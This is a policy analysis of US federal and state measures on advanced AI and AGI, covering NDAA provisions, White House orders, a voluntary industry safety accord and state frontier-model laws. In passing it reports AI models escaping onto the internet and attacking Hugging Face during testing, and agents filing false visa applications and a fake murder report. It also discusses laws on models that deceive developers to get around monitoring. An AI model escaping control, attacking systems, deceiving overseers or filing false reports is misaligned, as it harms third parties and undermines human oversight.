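
Rounds's bill was mostly a plan for getting AGI into the military. It called for guardrails but devoted more text to financing, and its strategy covered only "adoption." The enacted version covers governance and oversight as well as adoption, and adds the passages on human control. It also drops "General" from the title, but those additions weigh against seeing that change as a retreat.

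The wider scope could still work against the law's purpose. Under S. 2604, AGI would have been the committee's only subject. Under section 1535, the committee could devote most of a report to agents and chatbots that the Pentagon expects to buy next year, add a few paragraphs on AGI, and arguably meet its obligations. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the defense bill kept Rounds's definition, but it was removed before the final text for reasons that are not on the public record.

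At least one House member, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, wanted the Pentagon to look at loss of control directly. His amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have had the Secretary of Defense examine China's "efforts to prevent loss of control" over advanced AI. Members submit far more amendments than the House votes on, and section 1535 contains no such instruction.

### Does the committee exist?

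Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or that the committee had held a meeting. As of early December, there is still no known public record of its founding, members or publications.

The Pentagon may still be following the law, because Section 1535 does not require an announcement and the first document the Pentagon has to produce is the January report. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee.

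The law assigns seats by post, so the members should include Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In September, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for slower development, Stanley said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Michael has also helped to lead the White House's AI task force since October (CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026)).

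The Pentagon had already put fast adoption of AI ahead of reducing its risks. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows adoption. Congress asked for a policy on adoption and a policy on risk in the same sentence, and officials working under Hegseth's strategy could still write a candid report on the dangers of advanced AI.

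The section also provides the committee with no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due. They expect its members, who already have full-time jobs running large parts of the military, to be tempted to send subordinates. Subordinates can draft a report, but they would have more trouble settling a dispute between, say, the Air Force and the intelligence staff over how much autonomy to give a system.

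### Sections 1533 and 6601

Section 1533 covers AI the Pentagon already has or is considering buying. It creates a team under the chief digital and AI officer and requires it to write a common framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It must also let the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments, which could include those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

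The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system. A system is major if it meets three conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose failure would do serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations or the department's administration.

Systems still in research or testing do not count. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, easily meets the second condition, since Stanley says up to 2 million people use it each week. A targeting tool used by 40 analysts would not meet it, however much damage a mistake could do. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may well have few users at first, so the law could fail to cover them. The team can also write standards for smaller systems, but the law is unclear on whether the Pentagon must apply them.

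The deadlines are slow by the standards of AI development.

| Date | Section | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | 1535 | Steering committee exists |
| 1 June 2026 | 1533 | Assessment team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | 1533 | Lead offices named for each area of AI use |
| 31 January 2027 | 1535 | Report to Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | 1533 | Assessment framework complete |
| 31 December 2027 | 1535 | Steering committee expires |
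| 1 January 2028 | 1533 | Assessments of major systems complete |
| 31 December 2030 | 1533 | Assessment team expires |

The committee that is supposed to plan for the most advanced AI will thus expire one day before the Pentagon has to finish assessing the AI it already uses, so the two groups can learn from each other only while both are still working. One advantage of section 1533 over section 1535 is that the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, so the congressional committees should hear about progress well before the end.

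Section 6601 is meant to protect advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write security guidance that identifies weak points in AI companies' defenses and supply chains. The agency's AI Security Center, which Congress wrote into law a year earlier, is responsible for the work.

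Security matters to every other plan for superintelligence. If Congress made an American company delay a dangerous model, the delay would achieve little once a foreign intelligence service had copied the model's parameters. The company's own safeguards would achieve little too, since a thief can remove them. But Section 6601 only produces advice, which developers can ignore if they find it too expensive or inconvenient.

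Two other parts of the act put some pressure on private firms. One, Section 1513, requires the Pentagon to develop physical and digital security standards for AI and put them in its contracts, so a company that wants to sell AI to the military will have to comply. When it writes the standards, the Pentagon must weigh the benefit to national security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

Congress also attached the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act to the defense bill. The act lets the Treasury restrict American investment in sensitive technologies with links to China and other "countries of concern". Existing Treasury rules already ban or require notice of some investments in AI systems trained above set amounts of compute, and the act gives the Treasury clear authority to keep or change those rules. These federal compute thresholds apply to Americans who invest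 in AI abroad, but not to American developers.

### A first step, or too little?

The case for section 1535 starts with how little the government had done before it. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's chief AI office, worries that AGI could arrive with the government unprepared. He doesn't predict whether or when this will happen, but argues that the consequences would be so large that officials should think through their choices beforehand. A crash program to build AGI first might provoke China into a race, while a moratorium might hand China the lead. A single committee that has to consider adoption, adversaries and oversight together is at least suited to weighing such choices.

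Large bureaucracies also tend to neglect subjects that no senior official has to report on. Basumallik and colleagues think the January deadline could force the Pentagon to do planning it would otherwise put off. They note that similar committees have helped it make progress on software and autonomous systems.

Congress has often started by asking for information and added requirements later, as it did with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the fiscal 2024 defense act, Congress asked the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The next year it required annual reports on the weapons the Pentagon had approved under the directive. Section 1061 of the 2026 act added notice of every waiver. Both chambers' bills for 2027 would dictate some of the policy's content. If Congress treated AGI the same way, section 1535 would be the first of several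 clauses, each somewhat stricter than the last.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is only partly encouraging. Those weapons fall under the Pentagon, which the armed services committees oversee closely. Private companies build frontier models, mostly for civilian customers, and other committees claim jurisdiction over them. The defense bill can cover activity outside the military, as the investment rules show, but a licensing system for AI developers would be a much larger addition.

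That is also the main argument that the law does too little. Nothing in section 1535 would have applied to the attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models in summer 2026, so the companies had no duty under it to prevent, detect or report them. The committee could recommend such duties to Congress, but its mandate covers the Pentagon's own use of AI and the threat from adversaries, and an accident at an American company fits neither very well.

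Critics can also argue that the law may not even produce a good study, since it sets no penalty for a late or empty report. Basumallik and colleagues, who broadly support the committee, warn that Congress sometimes creates such bodies mainly to signal concern, and that without committed leaders they become "a box-checking exercise". They also worry about the 11 months between the report and the committee's expiry, when the law requires only meetings.

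Someone who wants a licensing system or a ban has little reason to oppose section 1535, since it costs almost nothing and blocks no stricter law. The political danger is that members of Congress can cite the committee as proof that the government is dealing with AGI, and the people most worried about superintelligence are right to resist that claim. By the reasoning of the previous section's worked example, the law costs so little that even a small reduction in risk would justify it, but it won't reduce the risk at all if the committee never meets.

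The report will be the first real evidence. It is due four weeks after Democrats take over both chambers, and they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. New committee chairs will be able to ask for the report if it doesn't arrive and hold hearings if it lacks detail. A useful report would define what the Pentagon means by AGI, list the signs of its approach that officials are watching for, and identify the military decisions they would refuse to hand over to it.

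### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could strengthen the 2026 provisions in the next defense act, but as of 5 December 2026 that act was still a bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212, a narrow margin for a bill that both parties usually support. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran. The House also arranged to attach a contested voter identification bill, the SAVE America Act, before sending the defense bill to the Senate.

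The Senate has not passed a version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill. Its Armed Services Committee approved one on 12 June by 18 to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Staff still began merging the House and Senate texts in September. Negotiators were still working on the compromise in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

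The hardest question, how much to spend, is unrelated to AI. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expects Congress to settle the defense policy bill and the defense budget together (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, was still looking for ways to reach $1.5 trillion, well above the $1.15 trillion in each chamber's bill (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*). In mid-November, Holland & Knight thought the bill would probably become law, though Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure that Trump would sign a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by early January, the new Congress will have to start over.

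As for content, none of the published overviews by Basumallik and colleagues, MeriTalk or Holland & Knight mentions a provision on AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in either version. An overview can miss a short clause in a bill of this size, so that is good evidence but not proof. The AI provisions they do describe are about the Pentagon's own systems:

- The House bill would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including those that arise in development and testing.
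- The House bill would also revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that helps to plan missions, which would be a "big change", an analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
- The Senate bill would promote AI agents throughout the department and allow a new combatant command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

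Two smaller provisions have some bearing on control of AI and on China. Section 231 of the House committee's bill, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would create a pilot program for technology that can verify that a human authorized a consequential action. That would help investigators tell whether a person ordered the action or an AI took it on its own initiative. Section 1248 of the Senate committee's bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4784* (2026), calls for a yearly assessment of what certain AI chips contribute to China's military.

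The incident program, which would require the Pentagon to track its own AI failures, is the most relevant to loss of control. The House approved it in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the committee had written it before the disclosure. The program would not cover a company that tests a model in its own data center, as OpenAI did.

Some people tried to get AGI into the bill. In March, With Honor (2026), an organization that supports military veterans in Congress, circulated a list of proposals, one of which would have given the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer the job of addressing threats from AGI. That would have made one official with a staff responsible for the subject, which section 1535 does not do. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, submitted an amendment on the risks of advanced AI with varying degrees of autonomy,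 including weapons that select targets without meaningful human control (House Rules Committee, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have made it into the House or Senate bill.

The negotiators could also use the defense bill to override state AI laws. Congress dropped an attempt to do that shortly before it passed the 2026 act, and Basumallik and colleagues thought in July that somebody might try again. If an override became law, it would change the rules for AI developers more than anything Congress has enacted about AGI, and developers would face fewer rules.

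The steering committee will expire in 2027 unless Congress extends it in this bill, in a separate law or in the fiscal 2028 act. If the 2028 act follows last year's schedule, the president will sign it 13 days before the committee expires.

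## What has the White House done?

The White House has moved faster than Congress on advanced AI, but mostly by asking companies to cooperate. In 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to offer voluntary testing of new models, renamed AI "Super Intelligence", obtained safety pledges from six companies and set up a task force. None of these steps limits the development of superintelligence or legally requires a company to submit a model for testing. But the administration has also held back new models made by two leading companies, using a binding directive for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI, so it has more control than its formal policy suggests.

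### The June order on advanced AI

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The order Trump later signed follows that approach.

Trump nearly signed an earlier version in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony after inviting AI executives to it. Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted." Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that might make the United States lose its lead over China.

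The draft could not have blocked much, since it already ruled out mandatory licensing. It differed from the final order mainly in how long companies could have given the government access to a model before sharing it with other partners, which the final order cut from up to 90 days to 30. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, also allowed 90 days for review but would have let officials forbid the release.

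Trump signed the final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber agency 60 days to design a process with three steps:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its cyber abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
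3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.

The public could wait longer than 30 days for a model, because that period ends when the first partners get it.

A benchmark tests what a model can do, so it avoids some of the problems with a threshold based on training compute. A model that took little compute to train could still be covered if it was good at hacking. But the order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at designing its own successors, or at hiding its intentions from its developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly on it, but it also prevents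 outsiders from checking whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Just before the White House briefed them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not published the framework.

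The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the June order as their authority for such a requirement, but it doesn't ban licensing, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department acted ten days later, probably under one of those powers.

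Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the order was voluntary in name only and that officials would use such orders to gain more control over AI. Sanders was right that the text doesn't require companies to do anything, but Thierer's prediction looked more plausible by the end of the month.

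### Does the government already approve releases?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, Transformer, 4 December 2026) describes a new Senate bill that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. According to the article, the bill would "in effect" formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House denies that it approves releases.

The clearest case of government control involves Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. On 30 June it said that Commerce had lifted the restrictions, according to a notice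 quoted by Willison (2026).

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but had never used one this broadly. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

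OpenAI's case is less clear. In late June the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company described this as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

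CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

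Both accounts could be true. OpenAI probably had the legal right to release GPT-5.6 in June without anyone's permission. But Anthropic's models were offline at the time because of a government directive, and OpenAI could reasonably fear a similar directive if it refused to cooperate. It also had other reasons to cooperate, since Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

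There is less evidence from after July. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". This suggests that American testing before release has become routine, but it does not suggest that companies must wait for a favorable result.

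Transformer's description therefore fits GPT-5.6 well, but it is too strong to describe a general system. Under a licensing law, a company would normally know what standard it had to meet, and releasing a model without a license would be illegal. A license would also give the company some assurance that it could keep selling the model. Anthropic had no such assurance. The government forced Fable offline even though Anthropic had worked with officials to find security flaws in it and, according to The Decoder, the officials raised no objection when the company announced the planned release.

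The White House has something like an informal veto over AI models. It can probably stop a model that alarms officials, but companies cannot predict when it will do so, and the public cannot tell whether safety is the reason. Just Security notes speculation that the administration singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

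### The new name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in its correspondence, communications and "non-statutory documents", as far as the law allows. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the order isn't retroactive, so existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The White House wants the new name to convey the technology's promise and rapid progress. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

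The order changes what officials call a technology, regardless of its abilities. The same day, Trump signed another order to put an AI chatbot on America.gov, a website for finding federal services. Both that chatbot and software that scores rental applicants are now "Super Intelligence" in official language, but neither is anywhere near artificial superintelligence (ASI). The renaming order contains no forecast of ASI, sets no goal of building it and assigns no agency to prepare for it.

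The new name can still cause confusion. On 30 September Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue". Before the order, most people who follow AI policy would have taken him to mean machines far more capable than people. Clayton was arguing against a pause on more advanced models, so he may have meant such machines, AI in general, or both.

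People who draft laws face a similar problem. Congress and the states still use "artificial intelligence" in statutes, and the president cannot change that by order. Some bills in Congress use "superintelligence" in the older, narrower sense. If a federal agency supported limits on "artificial superintelligence" while promoting "Super Intelligence", many readers would wrongly think it was contradicting itself. People who search government documents for plans about ASI will also find many documents about ordinary software.

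The confusion could become a legal problem if Congress adopted the new term. The order calls for proposed legislation to define "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. Crowell & Moring advise businesses to watch how the definition would affect the existing federal definition of "artificial intelligence" at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). If one statute defined "Super Intelligence" as all AI and another banned "superintelligence" without defining it carefully, a court might have to decide whether the ban covered chatbots.

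### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Also on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement with the president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk and Zuckerberg had helped stop the May draft.

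The companies promised four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The developer's technical staff | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems |
| Internal oversight | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and fix any problems |
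| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive the internal and external reports and make sure that the company fixes problems |

If a model under test finds a way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in the summer, the first layer should detect the escape and stop it. If the alarm fails, the internal team should find out why. The auditor should notice if the team misses or ignores the fault, and the board committee should hear about it from someone whose job does not depend on the model's release. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the period when the summer's attacks happened.

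But the Accord leaves the choice of tests and auditors to the companies. It sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies face no penalty for breaking their promises and do not have to publish their audits. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep a bad report private.

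The Accord also adds little to what the companies most active on safety had already promised. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would give outside evaluators employee-like access. The promises may matter more for signers that had made fewer commitments.

The same newsletter says the most important part of the Accord may be a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards. Amodei has said that companies need a narrow government waiver from antitrust law before they can discuss slowing down together, and the Accord might serve as one. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could themselves raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The firm's warning seems right, because a voluntary accord cannot suspend antitrust law. It might make the Justice Department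 less likely to sue, but private plaintiffs could still do so.

Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they have no legal force. The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but sets no date.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

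The Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, review existing laws and recommend how the government should respond to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon's report on AI beyond today's systems. Michael is involved in both reports. The Force's charter calls for addressing threats without overregulating, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

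The Force has also tried to supervise companies before finishing its report. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing and had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The Force replied that notifying victims and repairing harm are mandatory, and that it would not tolerate delays. Its statement specified no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

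On 3 December Force officials met representatives of the six companies and settled dates for carrying out the Accord. Transformer reported that the Force had "set" a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement that describes something closer to a joint plan.

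| Date | What the companies are to do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | They "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee review compliance | They "will aim" to do it |

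The auditor deadline has no known legal basis. Congress did not create the Force or give it power over companies, and the president cannot require companies to hire auditors simply by announcing a task force. The June order states that it does not authorize licensing. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing the date, and the dates don't apply to developers that never signed the Accord.

The closest thing to a legal sanction may be the ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, the FTC could investigate. A company that admitted it was late would be much harder to accuse of deception.

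The six companies may well meet the deadline anyway. Hiring an auditor is cheap for firms of their size, and they have seen what the government did to Anthropic in June. But they only have to hire the auditor by 31 December. The first audit could come much later, and people outside the company might never see it.

### The case for self-policing

Trump said at the signing that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Vice President JD Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration argues that developers know their models best and should make sure they are safe before release, and that existing law can deal with any harm. Clayton points to consumer protection and product liability laws, and Kupor adds that slowing American companies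 would not slow other countries.

Speed is an advantage of this approach. The companies signed the Accord about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face, and Congress has still not passed a law in response. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as they learn it does not work.

Liability law is a weaker safeguard than Clayton suggests. It relies on victims knowing that someone has harmed them, and PYMNTS reports that some organizations that AI models broke into over the summer never noticed. The prospect of paying damages can deter a careless company from causing ordinary losses, but no court could order compensation after a disaster that left people unable to control AI.

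Clayton's own comparisons also support regulation. He told CNBC that the United States had promoted aviation and safety together, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to lead, had done the same for investment and investor protection. But the government regulates both industries rather than leaving them to police themselves. Aircraft makers need federal certification for their designs, and the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts.

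The Force's leaders seem to recognize part of this problem. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials verify and enforce compliance. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. The Accord gives officials no power to enforce either idea, so if the Force recommends them in February, the administration will probably have to ask Congress for a law.

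## What do state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. None of the laws mentions superintelligence, but all three cover AI that escapes its developer's control, including AI that a company uses only internally. The laws are mainly meant to keep the state informed, and none lets officials stop a company from training, using or releasing a model because it is dangerous.

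### Three laws with nearly the same definitions

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The rewrite brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

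Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Illinois House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They count the operations in later training stages as well as the main run, which Heim and Koessler had advised against. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

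The revenue test spares small firms, but it could also miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. Such a laboratory could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so it could not be fined under them for failing to report.

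The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

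- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, so the state laws largely leave military uses of AI to Washington.

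### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

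The company decides what the framework promises. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence, yet his company xAI meets California's requirement with a bare-bones document. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more. New York might do better, because *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and lets a new state office write further rules.

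The laws differ more in their procedures than in their aims.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
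| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
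| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Even the highest of these fines, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that counts as large.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against an employee who warns the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. But this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section.

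The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

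The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. Bullock expects problems even with checking compliance. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding, and the Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Bullock and TechNet want different things, but both point out that nobody has settled what a competent audit of a frontier developer involves.

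### How far the laws reach toward superintelligence

The provisions most relevant to superintelligence cover internal use, because recursive self-improvement would take place mostly inside a company, with models the public had never seen. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have required review only before a model's release. The state laws apply earlier, requiring a large developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

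If a developer used a new model to design its successor, the state might learn of the danger from the next summary of internal risks, up to three months later. The longest waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed before a new model may do such work is also three months. Even after reading the summary, state officials could not use these laws to order the company to stop.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach for now in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but that waiting leaves society exposed. They therefore see the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. They also say California still has to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

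Reporting of loss of control has a high threshold. The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

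OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known example so far of what most people would call a loss of control. There were no reported injuries, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The fourth category might apply if the models deceived OpenAI along the way, but the company could dispute whether they did and how much the risk had risen.

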